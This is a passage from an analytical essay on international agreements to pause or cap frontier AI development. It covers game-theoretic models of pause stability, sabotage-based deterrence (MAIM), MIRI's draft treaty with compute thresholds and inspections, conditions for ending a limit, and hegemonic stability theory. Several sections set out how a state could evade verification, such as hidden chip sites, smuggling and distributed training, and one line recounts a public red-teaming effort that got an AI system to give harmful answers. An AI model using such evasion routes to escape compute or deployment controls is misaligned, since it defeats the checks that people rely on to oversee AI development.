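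- Mutual restraint: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- A breakout that nobody answers: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- A race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1

If monitors catch a breakout within the window, the other side restarts and the cheater gets 1 instead of 3.2. If the chance of catching it is c, cheating is no better than complying when 3.2(1 − c) + c is at most 2.5, so c must be at least about 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even when detection is far from certain, but at this threshold a breakout would still succeed about two times in three.

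A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same 32%. Neither government will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the costs Gan assumes, that buys enough monitoring only if the window is at least 6.9 months long, a minimum he calls the critical window.

The pause becomes harder to sustain because both countries keep installing chips. In the model, their compute doubles every six months. A follower that breaks out later starts just as far behind but has more chips, so it catches up sooner. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. It falls below the critical window in month 18.9, and from then on the losses from deterrence exceed the value of cooperation, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

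Rivals that are nearly equal have less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and kept pace without borrowing its ideas, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. If the two were level from the start, one that cheated would be ahead at once, so the time available depends on how long a lead it would need for the breakout to be decisive. Gan measures that lead in months of full-speed progress.

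| | Window at the start (months) | After 12 months | After 24 months | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follower six months behind, with less compute** | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 | month 18.9 |
| **Follower six months behind, with equal compute** | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | never |
| **Equals, 12-month lead decisive** | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 | month 12.4 |
| **Equals, 6-month lead decisive** | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | never |

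These results give some support to Amodei's view that a wider American lead would help make an agreement possible, since a follower that is further behind needs longer to catch up. But a wider lead might also mean that the leader expects to win more of a contested race, which reduces what the follower gains from cooperating. If the leader expects 60% of the control instead of half, cooperation ends in month 2.9. Gan's model doesn't link the two effects, so it can't show which would be stronger.

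The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but doubling the cost would rule out cooperation from the start. If both countries committed to the same safety research and could verify it, cooperation would become more valuable and could last until month 25.5. If slow decisions meant that a government took two months to restart, cooperation could last only until month 10.9. Compute that doubled every three months would also shorten the agreement. A pause that limited new chips as well as research should therefore last longer than one that limited only research.

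The dates themselves deserve little confidence. Gan had no evidence for the values that governments place on survival and control, so he presents the numbers as an illustration. He assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, and he counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it might expose. He also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in his simulation a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower kept advancing would still finish first. He fixes the leader's own window at 12 months. If that window also shrank, and a 12-month lead were decisive for a leader that cheated, cooperation would end in month 12.4.

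The earlier finding that danger favours restraint may not hold when a race is very dangerous. When Gan replaces the mild risks above with the 80% chance of catastrophe that his simulation gives for a race, the leader would rather stay paused than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to resume racing is therefore empty, and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. Cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. An agreement therefore needs a race to be dangerous enough that the rivals want to avoid it, but still safe enough that the leader would resume it to punish cheating.

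### Threats of sabotage

A government that expects to lose for good may prefer to act before its rival wins. Tingley, a political scientist, explains that when one side is about to grow stronger, it can't credibly promise not to exploit that strength later. The more the other side cares about the future, the more reason it has to fight now, which makes conflict more likely.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose using the threat of sabotage to enforce restraint. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state would not make an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without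 being destroyed.

The threat of sabotage works by lowering d. Suppose a breakout would be decisive 60% of the time, which rules out restraint. If sabotage stopped half of those successes, d would fall to 0.3, and a δ of 0.71 would be enough for restraint to hold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may be the default outcome, and that the threat alone could lead countries to avoid provocative projects. It also expresses considerable doubt about how likely or stable the standoff would be.

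The threat works only if rivals can see a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Mueller also expects outsiders to have trouble monitoring progress towards human-level AI with any precision. A nuclear missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a large training run could be meant for a bid for dominance or for an ordinary product. A government might therefore miss a real breakout or attack a project that posed no threat.

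Rivals must also be able to stop the projects they detect. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes how a country could hide its facilities, strengthen them, or spread them among allies. These defences are expensive and may achieve little if any weak point remains, which favours the attacker. However, a project that partly survives can be rebuilt. If sabotage delayed it by only a few months, the country would resume the race with better defences and more reason to hurry.

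The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to escalate step by step, in a way that is dangerous but manageable. Mueller, however, warns that the most extreme attacks could start a major war. He adds that a country trying to deter sabotage would probably have to threaten more than equal damage to the attacker's AI industry, which makes each exchange more dangerous than the last. After a covert attack, the victim may also not know whom to punish and could blame the wrong country.

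One side may also be unwilling to carry out the threat. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies develop the technology first, then copy it and put it to better use, which sabotage would prevent. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private company. If Beijing reasoned this way, the United States would have little sabotage to fear, and MAIM would do little to slow American development.

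Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that powerful states would probably threaten to sabotage projects they saw as a danger to their survival anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. This reasonably answers the charge that MAIM would introduce a new danger. It is less convincing on the problem of observing a rival's progress, because threats alone don't show what is happening inside a data centre.

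Some supporters would therefore go beyond threats and have an international body run the largest AI facilities, with off-switches that each member state could use. A state would then know more about its rivals' projects and could stop one without attacking it. But it would have to give those rivals the same access to its own most valuable projects, which requires at least as much openness as an agreed pause would.

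## Draft agreements, checks on compliance and conditions for ending them

How much openness a pause requires depends on what the parties promise and how they check compliance. The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that fears superintelligence would kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose fifteen articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. They acknowledge that the political will to sign the agreement doesn't exist and that many of its numbers are guesses.

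### Who joins and who decides

The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. Each could also veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would coordinate inspections and update the technical rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

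Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. In a post defending the plan, MIRI adds that members could refuse to import AI services from these countries, and could offer newcomers supervised use of their computing clusters. If any country still pursued superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against such actions. This promise is most believable when the target is a small country. If China bombed an American data centre, the promise would probably not stop the United States from responding.

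The draft's rule on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites, has a weakness. A country must open a site within 24 hours once the council calls for a visit, but the council can only call for one by consensus. With the United States and China as the only members, each could block inspections of its own sites. The two countries with the most chips would therefore face the weakest inspections, although each could still watch the other with satellites and spies, and a veto would itself arouse suspicion.

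Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to the full agreement. Washington and Beijing would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. They would then set up secure communication lines, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year and give notice of large training runs. They would test inspection methods on each other and negotiate the ban only after these steps. The hotline for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles an early step on this route. A drawback of going slowly is that more chips will be in more places by the time the ban begins.

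### Why drafts count chips and computing operations

A ban on dangerous capabilities would be more direct than a limit on the number of operations used in training, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Developers can, however, estimate how many operations a training run will use. This number is only a rough guide to danger, but inspectors can compare it with the number of chips and how long they run.

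The chips also come from very few suppliers. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear goods that governments already control, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. But China is building its own supply chain, and each factory that succeeds there adds a supplier to monitor.

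Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power. The H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit for counting AI chips, draws about 700 watts. A site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines that satellites can see.

### What the draft would restrict

The limits on training depend on the number of operations:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** a ban on training new models.
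- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** developers must hand over their code and data for review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Below 10²²:** no oversight.

The draft bans more than 10²³ operations of further training on existing models. People could keep using these models, which matters because developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the frontier to leave a margin for better training methods.

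Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Governments would have 120 days to find and gather these groups of chips, but the draft's more detailed schedule allows two years for groups of 16 to 100 H100s. A group of 100 could reach the banned level in 117 days, so a developer that started early could finish a forbidden run before governments found the chips.

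Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell whether the chips were training a model or running one, operators would have to switch them off.

The draft also restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on spreading training across many sites, and on better AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

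### How a fixed threshold erodes

The restriction on research exists because a limit on operations weakens as training methods improve. If the operations needed for a given capability fall 3-fold each year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 27 × 10²⁴. If they fall 6-fold each year, the same run would achieve what once took 216 × 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues use the 3-fold figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a direct check for newer models that match older ones with less compute. It found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but the data were limited and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". The table shows what several of these rates would mean for MIRI's limits.

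| Yearly fall in compute needed | Effective training permitted after three years | Years until an unmonitored run of 10²² matches a run of 10²⁴ today | Time for 16 H100s to match a run of 10²⁴ today, after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 times | 6.6 | 91 days |
| 3-fold | 27 times | 4.2 | 27 days |
| 6-fold | 216 times | 2.6 | 3.4 days |
| 10-fold | 1,000 times | 2.0 | 18 hours |

Better hardware adds to the problem. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the number of operations a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a 3-fold yearly gain from better methods, this would make a given capability about 59 times cheaper after three years. If AI takes over much of AI research, progress could be even faster.

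However, past rates may exaggerate how quickly a low limit would erode. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates to two changes whose benefits depend on scale. These were the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. If later improvements also help large training runs most, developers limited to small runs would gain less from them.

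The Coalition Technical Body could lower the limits immediately if it saw a danger, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. It could not keep lowering them for long. If the threshold for the ban had to fall 6-fold a year, it would reach about 4.6 × 10²¹ operations after three years, below the level at which the draft now requires any monitoring. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those computers even if governments could.

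The limit on compute therefore depends on the restriction on research, which is much harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They admit that a small team with common hardware could escape notice, especially if it worked on an approach other than today's deep learning.

A cheat could also spread training across many small groups of chips. The draft counts chips as one group if fast connections link them or they work on the same task, even when they are in different buildings. But owners of small groups don't have to declare them, so inspectors would need to detect connections between chips that they may not know exist.

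### What a hidden site could achieve

How hard it is to find a secret data centre depends mostly on its size. The next table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of computing speed and detection with a larger run of 10²⁶ operations, Belfield's figure for the frontier in 2024. The fourth column assumes three years of threefold improvement.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to match 10²⁶ after three years | Difficulty of finding the site |
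|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 10 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | 4.3 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 43 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | 1.2 years | Difficult below this size |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's limit in less than two weeks, but it would need years to match a frontier training run of 2024. Inspectors would therefore have time to find the site at first, but after three years of better training methods they would have only about six weeks.

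Smuggling makes chips harder to count. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is enough for ten sites of 10,000 chips. They argue that no single method has to find everything. Investigators could compare sales records with declared chips, visit buildings that use unusual amounts of power (including aluminium smelters), and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Large projects also involve many people, any of whom might talk. This is a good reason to think a hidden site with 100,000 chips would be found, but a weaker one for a site with 1,000.

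Many of these checks already exist. Governments have satellites, sales records, power data and informants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors could also stand guard in data centres from the start. Chips that report their location or block forbidden work were still mostly designs in November 2025. Scher and colleagues thought that developing versions secure against a skilled government would take another two to five years. Firmware updates could add some tracking sooner, but owners could decline to install them.

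Nobody knows how hard it would be to check what finished models are being used for. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to developing superintelligence. That assumption now looks doubtful if, as Amodei believes, AI is already speeding up AI research. An agreement signed today might also need to allow inspections of how models are used, which would be more intrusive.

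### A lighter design

Belfield proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear ones. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether members follow them and help spread the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries restrict nuclear exports to states that don't comply with the IAEA's safeguards.

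This proposal is mainly a safety standard rather than a limit on pace, because companies could keep building larger models. National regulators would examine training runs above about 10²⁶ operations and might eventually require approval for them. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems. But better methods also make smaller models more capable, so a rising threshold would let dangerous models go unexamined sooner than a fixed one would.

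The system could start with a basic chip registry, which would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspections of data centres would come much later. The IAEA adopted its model agreement on inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

The two designs would require a rival to reveal very different things.

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
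|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Location, type and number in every group above 16 H100s | Ownership and transfers of advanced chips, and the location of large data centres |
| **Use of chips** | Declared tasks, with continuous checks at the site | Anonymised usage reports, with spot checks later |
| **Training** | All code and data for runs above 10²² operations | Risk assessments and security measures for frontier runs |
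| **Models** | Copies from during and after monitored runs | Test results and access for outside testers |
| **Researchers** | Interviews and embedded auditors | Interviews only as a distant possibility |

Governments may fear that inspectors will steal secrets. Under MIRI's draft, the agency would pass everything it learns to both Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues accept that sensitive information could leak, and propose supervising inspectors, recording what they look at and forbidding them to remove data. Military and intelligence sites could have lighter physical inspections and more automated ones. A government would most likely hide a forbidden project at one of these sites, so making inspections more acceptable in this way would also make them less useful.

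Belfield suggests checks that reveal much less to the auditor. One method would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing, so the method can't replace an inspection to check whether a declared task is what its owner claims. It is also still a proposal.

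Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to American chip controls and fears of Chinese spying. The lighter design may be easier to start because it leaves out the rival whose behaviour matters most. China could join later in return for chips, but would have to accept standards that others had written.

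### How a limit would end

A government considering a pause will want to know how the pause can end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight earlier agreements on weapons, warships and the environment. None includes a condition for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their terms for ending mainly cover what happens when one member wants to leave.

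Finke considers a cap on training compute that NATO members and China have signed, and asks what conditions should allow them to raise or remove it. A good condition should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the danger has fallen. It should also preserve sovereignty by leaving members a plausible way out, be verifiable by members, and have a precedent in past treaties. Finke ranks the criteria in that order and grades the options as follows.

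| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
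| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for ending a limit, but it is hard to define. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Counting incidents has a different flaw, because anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose.

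Finke therefore recommends a limit of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a member could leave with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke includes this exit in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and would drop it if no such country existed.

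Five years is much longer than the 19 months that cooperation lasts in the main case of Gan's model. A known end date also gives companies time to prepare for a burst of development when the limit expires. But an agreement with no end date is harder to sign. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. Governments may change their minds about AI quickly, so Finke expects them to prefer an agreement they can leave. A state that feels trapped is also more likely to cheat. Fearon's model suggests that negotiators will hold out longer over terms that could bind them for decades.

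MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its limits only after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and experts agree that the methods work. The United States and China would both have to consent. The United States would give up its technological lead at the start, and China could later refuse to lift the limits. The United States could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. When it signed, it would therefore need to trust that China would not keep the limits in place merely to hold it back.

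What happens if talks fail affects which government has more bargaining power. Under Finke's plan, the limit ends unless members agree to extend it, which favours the government most eager to resume. Under MIRI's, the limit stays until both agree to lift it, which favours the more cautious government or the one that gains most from the freeze. Even a treaty without an end date may not last. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which was officially of unlimited duration.

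The longer a limit lasts, the more people lose by waiting for better AI. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and members could keep making chips to run existing models. They admit that people would still lose useful capabilities and that the limit would hurt industry and financial markets. They consider these losses acceptable because even a 10% chance of human extinction would be far worse. A government that puts the risk much lower might accept only a limit that ends after five years unless that government agrees to renew it.

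## Why a leading state might make cooperation possible

Under any agreement on frontier AI, someone must pay for inspectors, notice cheating and respond to it. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a council run jointly by the United States and China would do this work. An older idea is that a single state will do most of it if that state is so much larger than the others that it gains even after paying for everything. Political scientists call such a state a hegemon, or leading state, and the idea hegemonic stability theory. They developed it to explain money and trade.

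### Kindleberger's account of the 1930s

The theory goes back to the economist Charles Kindleberger and his book *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), which tries to explain why the Great Depression was so deep and lasted so long. Mehrling (2015), in *The World in Depression, a Money View*, quotes his answer from the 1986 edition. The world economy was unstable and needed a stabilizer, but between 1929 and 1931 Britain "could not act as a stabilizer, and the United States would not". Britain, which had led before the First World War, no longer had the means, while the United States did but put its own recovery first. Each country's efforts to protect itself made the slump worse for the others and eventually for itself.

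Kindleberger gave the leader three jobs and later added the last two on this list:

- keep its market open to goods that other countries can't sell elsewhere
- lend abroad for long periods when other lenders pull back
- lend cash quickly in a financial panic
- keep exchange rates fairly stable
- coordinate countries' monetary policies

Most of these jobs burden the leader at a bad time. In a slump, its own farmers and manufacturers also want protection from imports. A small country that kept its market open would face the same political opposition and hardly affect world demand, so it has little reason to try. Kindleberger concluded that the world economy needs "one stabilizer". According to Mehrling, he did not think cooperation between finance ministers or central banks was enough.

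Economists have since emphasized other causes. *Still Fettered After All These Years* (Eichengreen, 2002) describes a near-consensus that monetary policy mistakes, banking crises and the collapse of the gold standard caused much of the damage. The two accounts overlap, because a leader that lent freely might have saved some of the banks. But central banks could presumably have avoided some of their mistakes without a leader.

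### When one state will pay for everyone

Kindleberger treated a stable world economy as a public good, which benefits every country whether or not it contributes. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson had explained when a group will provide such a good for itself.

Suppose it costs 10 a year to uphold a rule on AI, and the rule is worth 30 to all states together. A state that receives 40% of the benefit gains 12, so it could pay the full cost and still be 2 better off. A state that receives 25% gains 7.5 and would lose 2.5 by paying alone. A state will pay for everyone if its share of the benefit exceeds the cost divided by the total benefit, which here is one third. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member passes this test. He expected such a group to obtain the shared benefit even without a formal agreement.

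The test is how much a state benefits, which need not match its wealth or the size of its army. A country whose banks, hospitals and power grid all depend on the internet would gain a lot from a rule against rogue AI agents. But a government acts on the benefit it expects, so a government that doubts the benefit will not contribute, however rich it is.

In the example, a leader that pays alone gains only 2, while the other states share 18 without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The leader also provides less than would be best for the group. If stricter inspections cost another 10 and were worth another 20, the group would gain 10, but the leader would receive only 8 of the 20 and so would not pay for them.

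Having two possible leaders can be worse than having one. If the United States and China each received 40% of the benefit, worth 12 to each, either would pay the full cost of 10 if it had to, but would much rather let the other pay. If both offered to pay, they would split the cost and each would gain 7. When neither knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each offers with a probability of two in seven, so about 51% of the time neither does. Olson thought states were unlikely to make this mistake permanently, since they would see that nobody had paid. But if a danger develops in months, even a temporary standoff could do harm.

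### Provider, enforcer and broker

A leading state can support an agreement in several ways, and each requires different resources. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (Eichengreen 1987) distinguishes a "carrot" version of the theory from a "stick" version. In the carrot version, the leader pays for the public good itself or rewards others for taking part. It could, for instance, fund the inspectors' equipment or give away its safety research. Such a leader needs wealth, a large enough share of the benefit, and domestic politics that allow it to spend money on foreigners.

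In the coercive version of the argument, the leader enforces cooperation. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, quote the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who wrote in 1975 that a dominant "core" sets and enforces the rules of economic exchange. Weaker countries accept the rules partly because of the core's power and partly because their own economies grow under them.

Krasner (1976) explains in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* that an enforcer's power comes from having less to lose than its partners if trade stops. Any country would lose income and have to move workers and factories to other uses, but a large, advanced economy would suffer less, so its partners have reason to believe its threats. Such a state can offer access to its market, withhold aid, or undercut a weaker country's exports elsewhere. It can also use force, though Krasner considered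 this an inefficient way to change economic policies and unlikely against medium-sized states. An enforcer therefore needs something that others want and can't easily replace, and that it can withhold without losing much itself. Advanced AI chips fit this description as long as the alternatives are much worse.

A model in Eichengreen's 1987 paper shows that even a strong state may not want to punish. Two countries share a monetary system, and either can devalue its currency, which makes its exports cheaper and takes business from the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a devaluation moves 10 units of output to the country that devalues from the other, and that the disruption causes losses of 16 units, shared in proportion to the countries' size.

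If the countries are equally large, the one that devalues gains 10, bears 8 of the disruption and comes out 2 ahead. The other loses 10 in output and bears 8 of the disruption, for a total loss of 18. Devaluing as well would win back the 10 but add another 8 of disruption, reducing its loss to 16, so it retaliates. Both countries can foresee this, so neither devalues.

Now suppose one country is four times the size of the other. The small one bears only 3.2 of the disruption and gains 6.8 by devaluing. The large one loses 22.8, but it doesn't retaliate because that would raise its loss to 25.6. In this model, similarly sized countries deter each other, while a dominant country tolerates cheating by a small one. This result assumes that the leader can punish only by devaluing too. A leader that could cut off aid or chips instead might lose less by punishing. But if resuming the race were the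 only punishment for breaking a pace rule, a leading state would probably not use it against a small country.

A broker proposes terms and carries messages between governments that don't trust each other. It needs access to both sides, enough expertise to draft workable terms, and a reputation for relaying messages accurately, but not great wealth or an army. In the earlier game with two test protocols, a broker that persuaded both states to accept the same one would raise their average payoff from 1.2 to 2.5. A broker achieves much less in a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would still gain by cheating on the terms.

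Power can help a broker call a meeting, but the parties still have to bargain. Eichengreen found that negotiation and collaboration were central to the international monetary system even when Britain or the United States dominated it.

### The argument and its weak points

The theory in its strongest form has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Upholding a rule benefits all states, including those that don't pay.
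2. States can't organize themselves to share the cost, because each waits for the others.
3. One state gains enough to pay alone, or is strong enough to make the others pay.
4. Its government understands this and is able to act on it.
5. Therefore that state will uphold the rule, and without such a state nobody will.

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) separates a "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive" one and argues that both depend on the first two premises. The first premise is often false, because countries can leave others out of a trade agreement and a lender can choose whom to rescue. If members can exclude those who don't contribute from the benefits, they have less need of a leader to pay for everyone.

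AI rules differ in whether members can keep the benefits to themselves. A rule that prevents an engineered pandemic protects people in every country, including those whose governments refused to sign. But members could reserve chips, test results and access to the best models for each other. A rule limiting the pace of AI development is close to a pure public good, which is awkward because a state that secretly races still gets some of the safety that the others' restraint provides.

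A leader can use its strength to benefit its followers or to exploit them. In Eichengreen's summary of the distinction, a benevolent leader makes everyone who takes part better off, while a coercive one may push the costs onto smaller states or keep most of the benefits. If the leader in the earlier example makes the others contribute 8 of the 10, it ends up with 10 and they have 10 between them. If it makes them contribute 17, it ends up with 19 and they have 1 between them. On average, they are still slightly better off than without the rule, but a state that never wanted the rule would be paying for something it doesn't value.

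A leader strong enough to collect 8 will be tempted to collect 17. A leader that collects nothing pays while the others grow richer. Eichengreen suggests that a dominant state's willingness to stabilize the system tends to weaken its ability to do so later. American allies narrowed the gap with the United States after the war. Webb and Krasner's figures show that American output per person was more than two and a half times West Germany's in 1953 and about 1.4 times in 1975. Other causes, such as recovery from the war, must account for much of the narrowing.

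The coercive strand also need not assume a shared interest. Webb and Krasner describe a "security" version of the theory, in which some states would rather not have an open economy because it would strengthen their rivals. The leader still wants openness, which Krasner argued raises its income, speeds its growth while its lead is increasing, and makes other countries more dependent on it. Those gains would give it a reason to uphold trade rules, but a state that leads in AI may see more to gain from racing than from a limit on pace.

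The second premise is doubtful as well. If two states each receive 25% of the benefit, they gain 15 between them, so they could split the cost of 10 and each be 2.5 better off. Snidal concluded that cooperation need not disappear when a leader declines. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with him but considered his argument ill-founded and offered a different model. Even Krasner did not think a leader was strictly necessary, since he expected many small, highly developed states to trade openly too. The political scientist David Lake, whom Webb and Krasner cite, argued that two dominant states could also cooperate.

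A state capable of leading isn't sufficient either if its government is unwilling to lead, as Kindleberger complained of the United States. The more defensible claim is that a willing leader makes cooperation more likely, especially when the benefits are hard to withhold and many states would have to share the burden.

### Inferring leadership from success

Inferring leadership from the outcome it should explain makes the theory impossible to refute. If trade is open, someone can always conclude that the largest state must have led, and if trade collapses, that it must have been too weak or unwilling to lead.

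Krasner avoided part of this problem by measuring power and openness separately. He judged power by the size of each economy, income per person, and shares of world trade and investment. He judged openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how concentrated trade was in regional blocs. By his own count, the theory fully explained only three of six periods.

| Period | Trade | Strongest economy | Does the theory fit? |
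|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Opening | Britain, rising | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Closing slightly | Britain, starting to slip | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Opening | Britain, declining further | Not fully |
| 1919–1939 | Closing | United States, mostly not leading | Not fully |
| 1945–1960 | Opening | United States, dominant | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | Still open | United States, declining | Not fully |

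He explained the cases that fit poorly by arguing that states tend to keep old policies until a crisis forces a change, because those policies strengthen the groups that benefit from them. London's financiers resisted any retreat from openness long after Britain's lead had shrunk. In the United States, a century of tariffs had protected industries that competed with imports, and committees in Congress gave almost any group that wanted protection a way to get it.

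This is useful evidence for Kindleberger's claim that the United States would not lead, because it does not rely on the Depression. His claim that the United States could have led is less secure. Britain's share of world trade around 1880 was more than twice that of the next country, whereas America's in 1928 was only 26% larger than Britain's. Krasner left open whether the United States was big enough at the time to create an open system.

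In the 1970s, Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all warned that American decline would bring instability and more closed economies. Krasner dated the start of that decline to as early as 1960, Kindleberger to between 1963 and 1971, and Gilpin to after the mid-1960s. Webb and Krasner checked these predictions in 1989 and found that trade was still growing faster than output and tariffs were at historic lows, though growth had slowed and exchange rates had become less stable.

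One could conclude that the theory was wrong, or that the United States still dominated. Its share of the combined output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had fallen from 58% in 1953 to 39% in 1975, but had then held steady. Or one could appeal to delay again, although Webb and Krasner admit that nobody had systematically worked out how long the delay should be. A theory that can fit the same facts in so many ways gives little guidance about the future. To test it on AI, one would have to say in advance which state has the resources and the will to lead, and then see whether an agreement follows.

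The theory's origins are also a reason for some caution. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, recalls that American scholars found it natural to focus on dominance because their own country's dominance seemed to be fading. Meardon, in *On Kindleberger and Hegemony*, quotes a 1970 remark in which Kindleberger attributed his view of American intervention to "instinct, or political prejudice". He thought that power vacuums get filled and that the United States was helping to fill one. Americans therefore had reasons to like the theory that were unrelated to the evidence, though it could still be true.

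### When the leader is also a contestant

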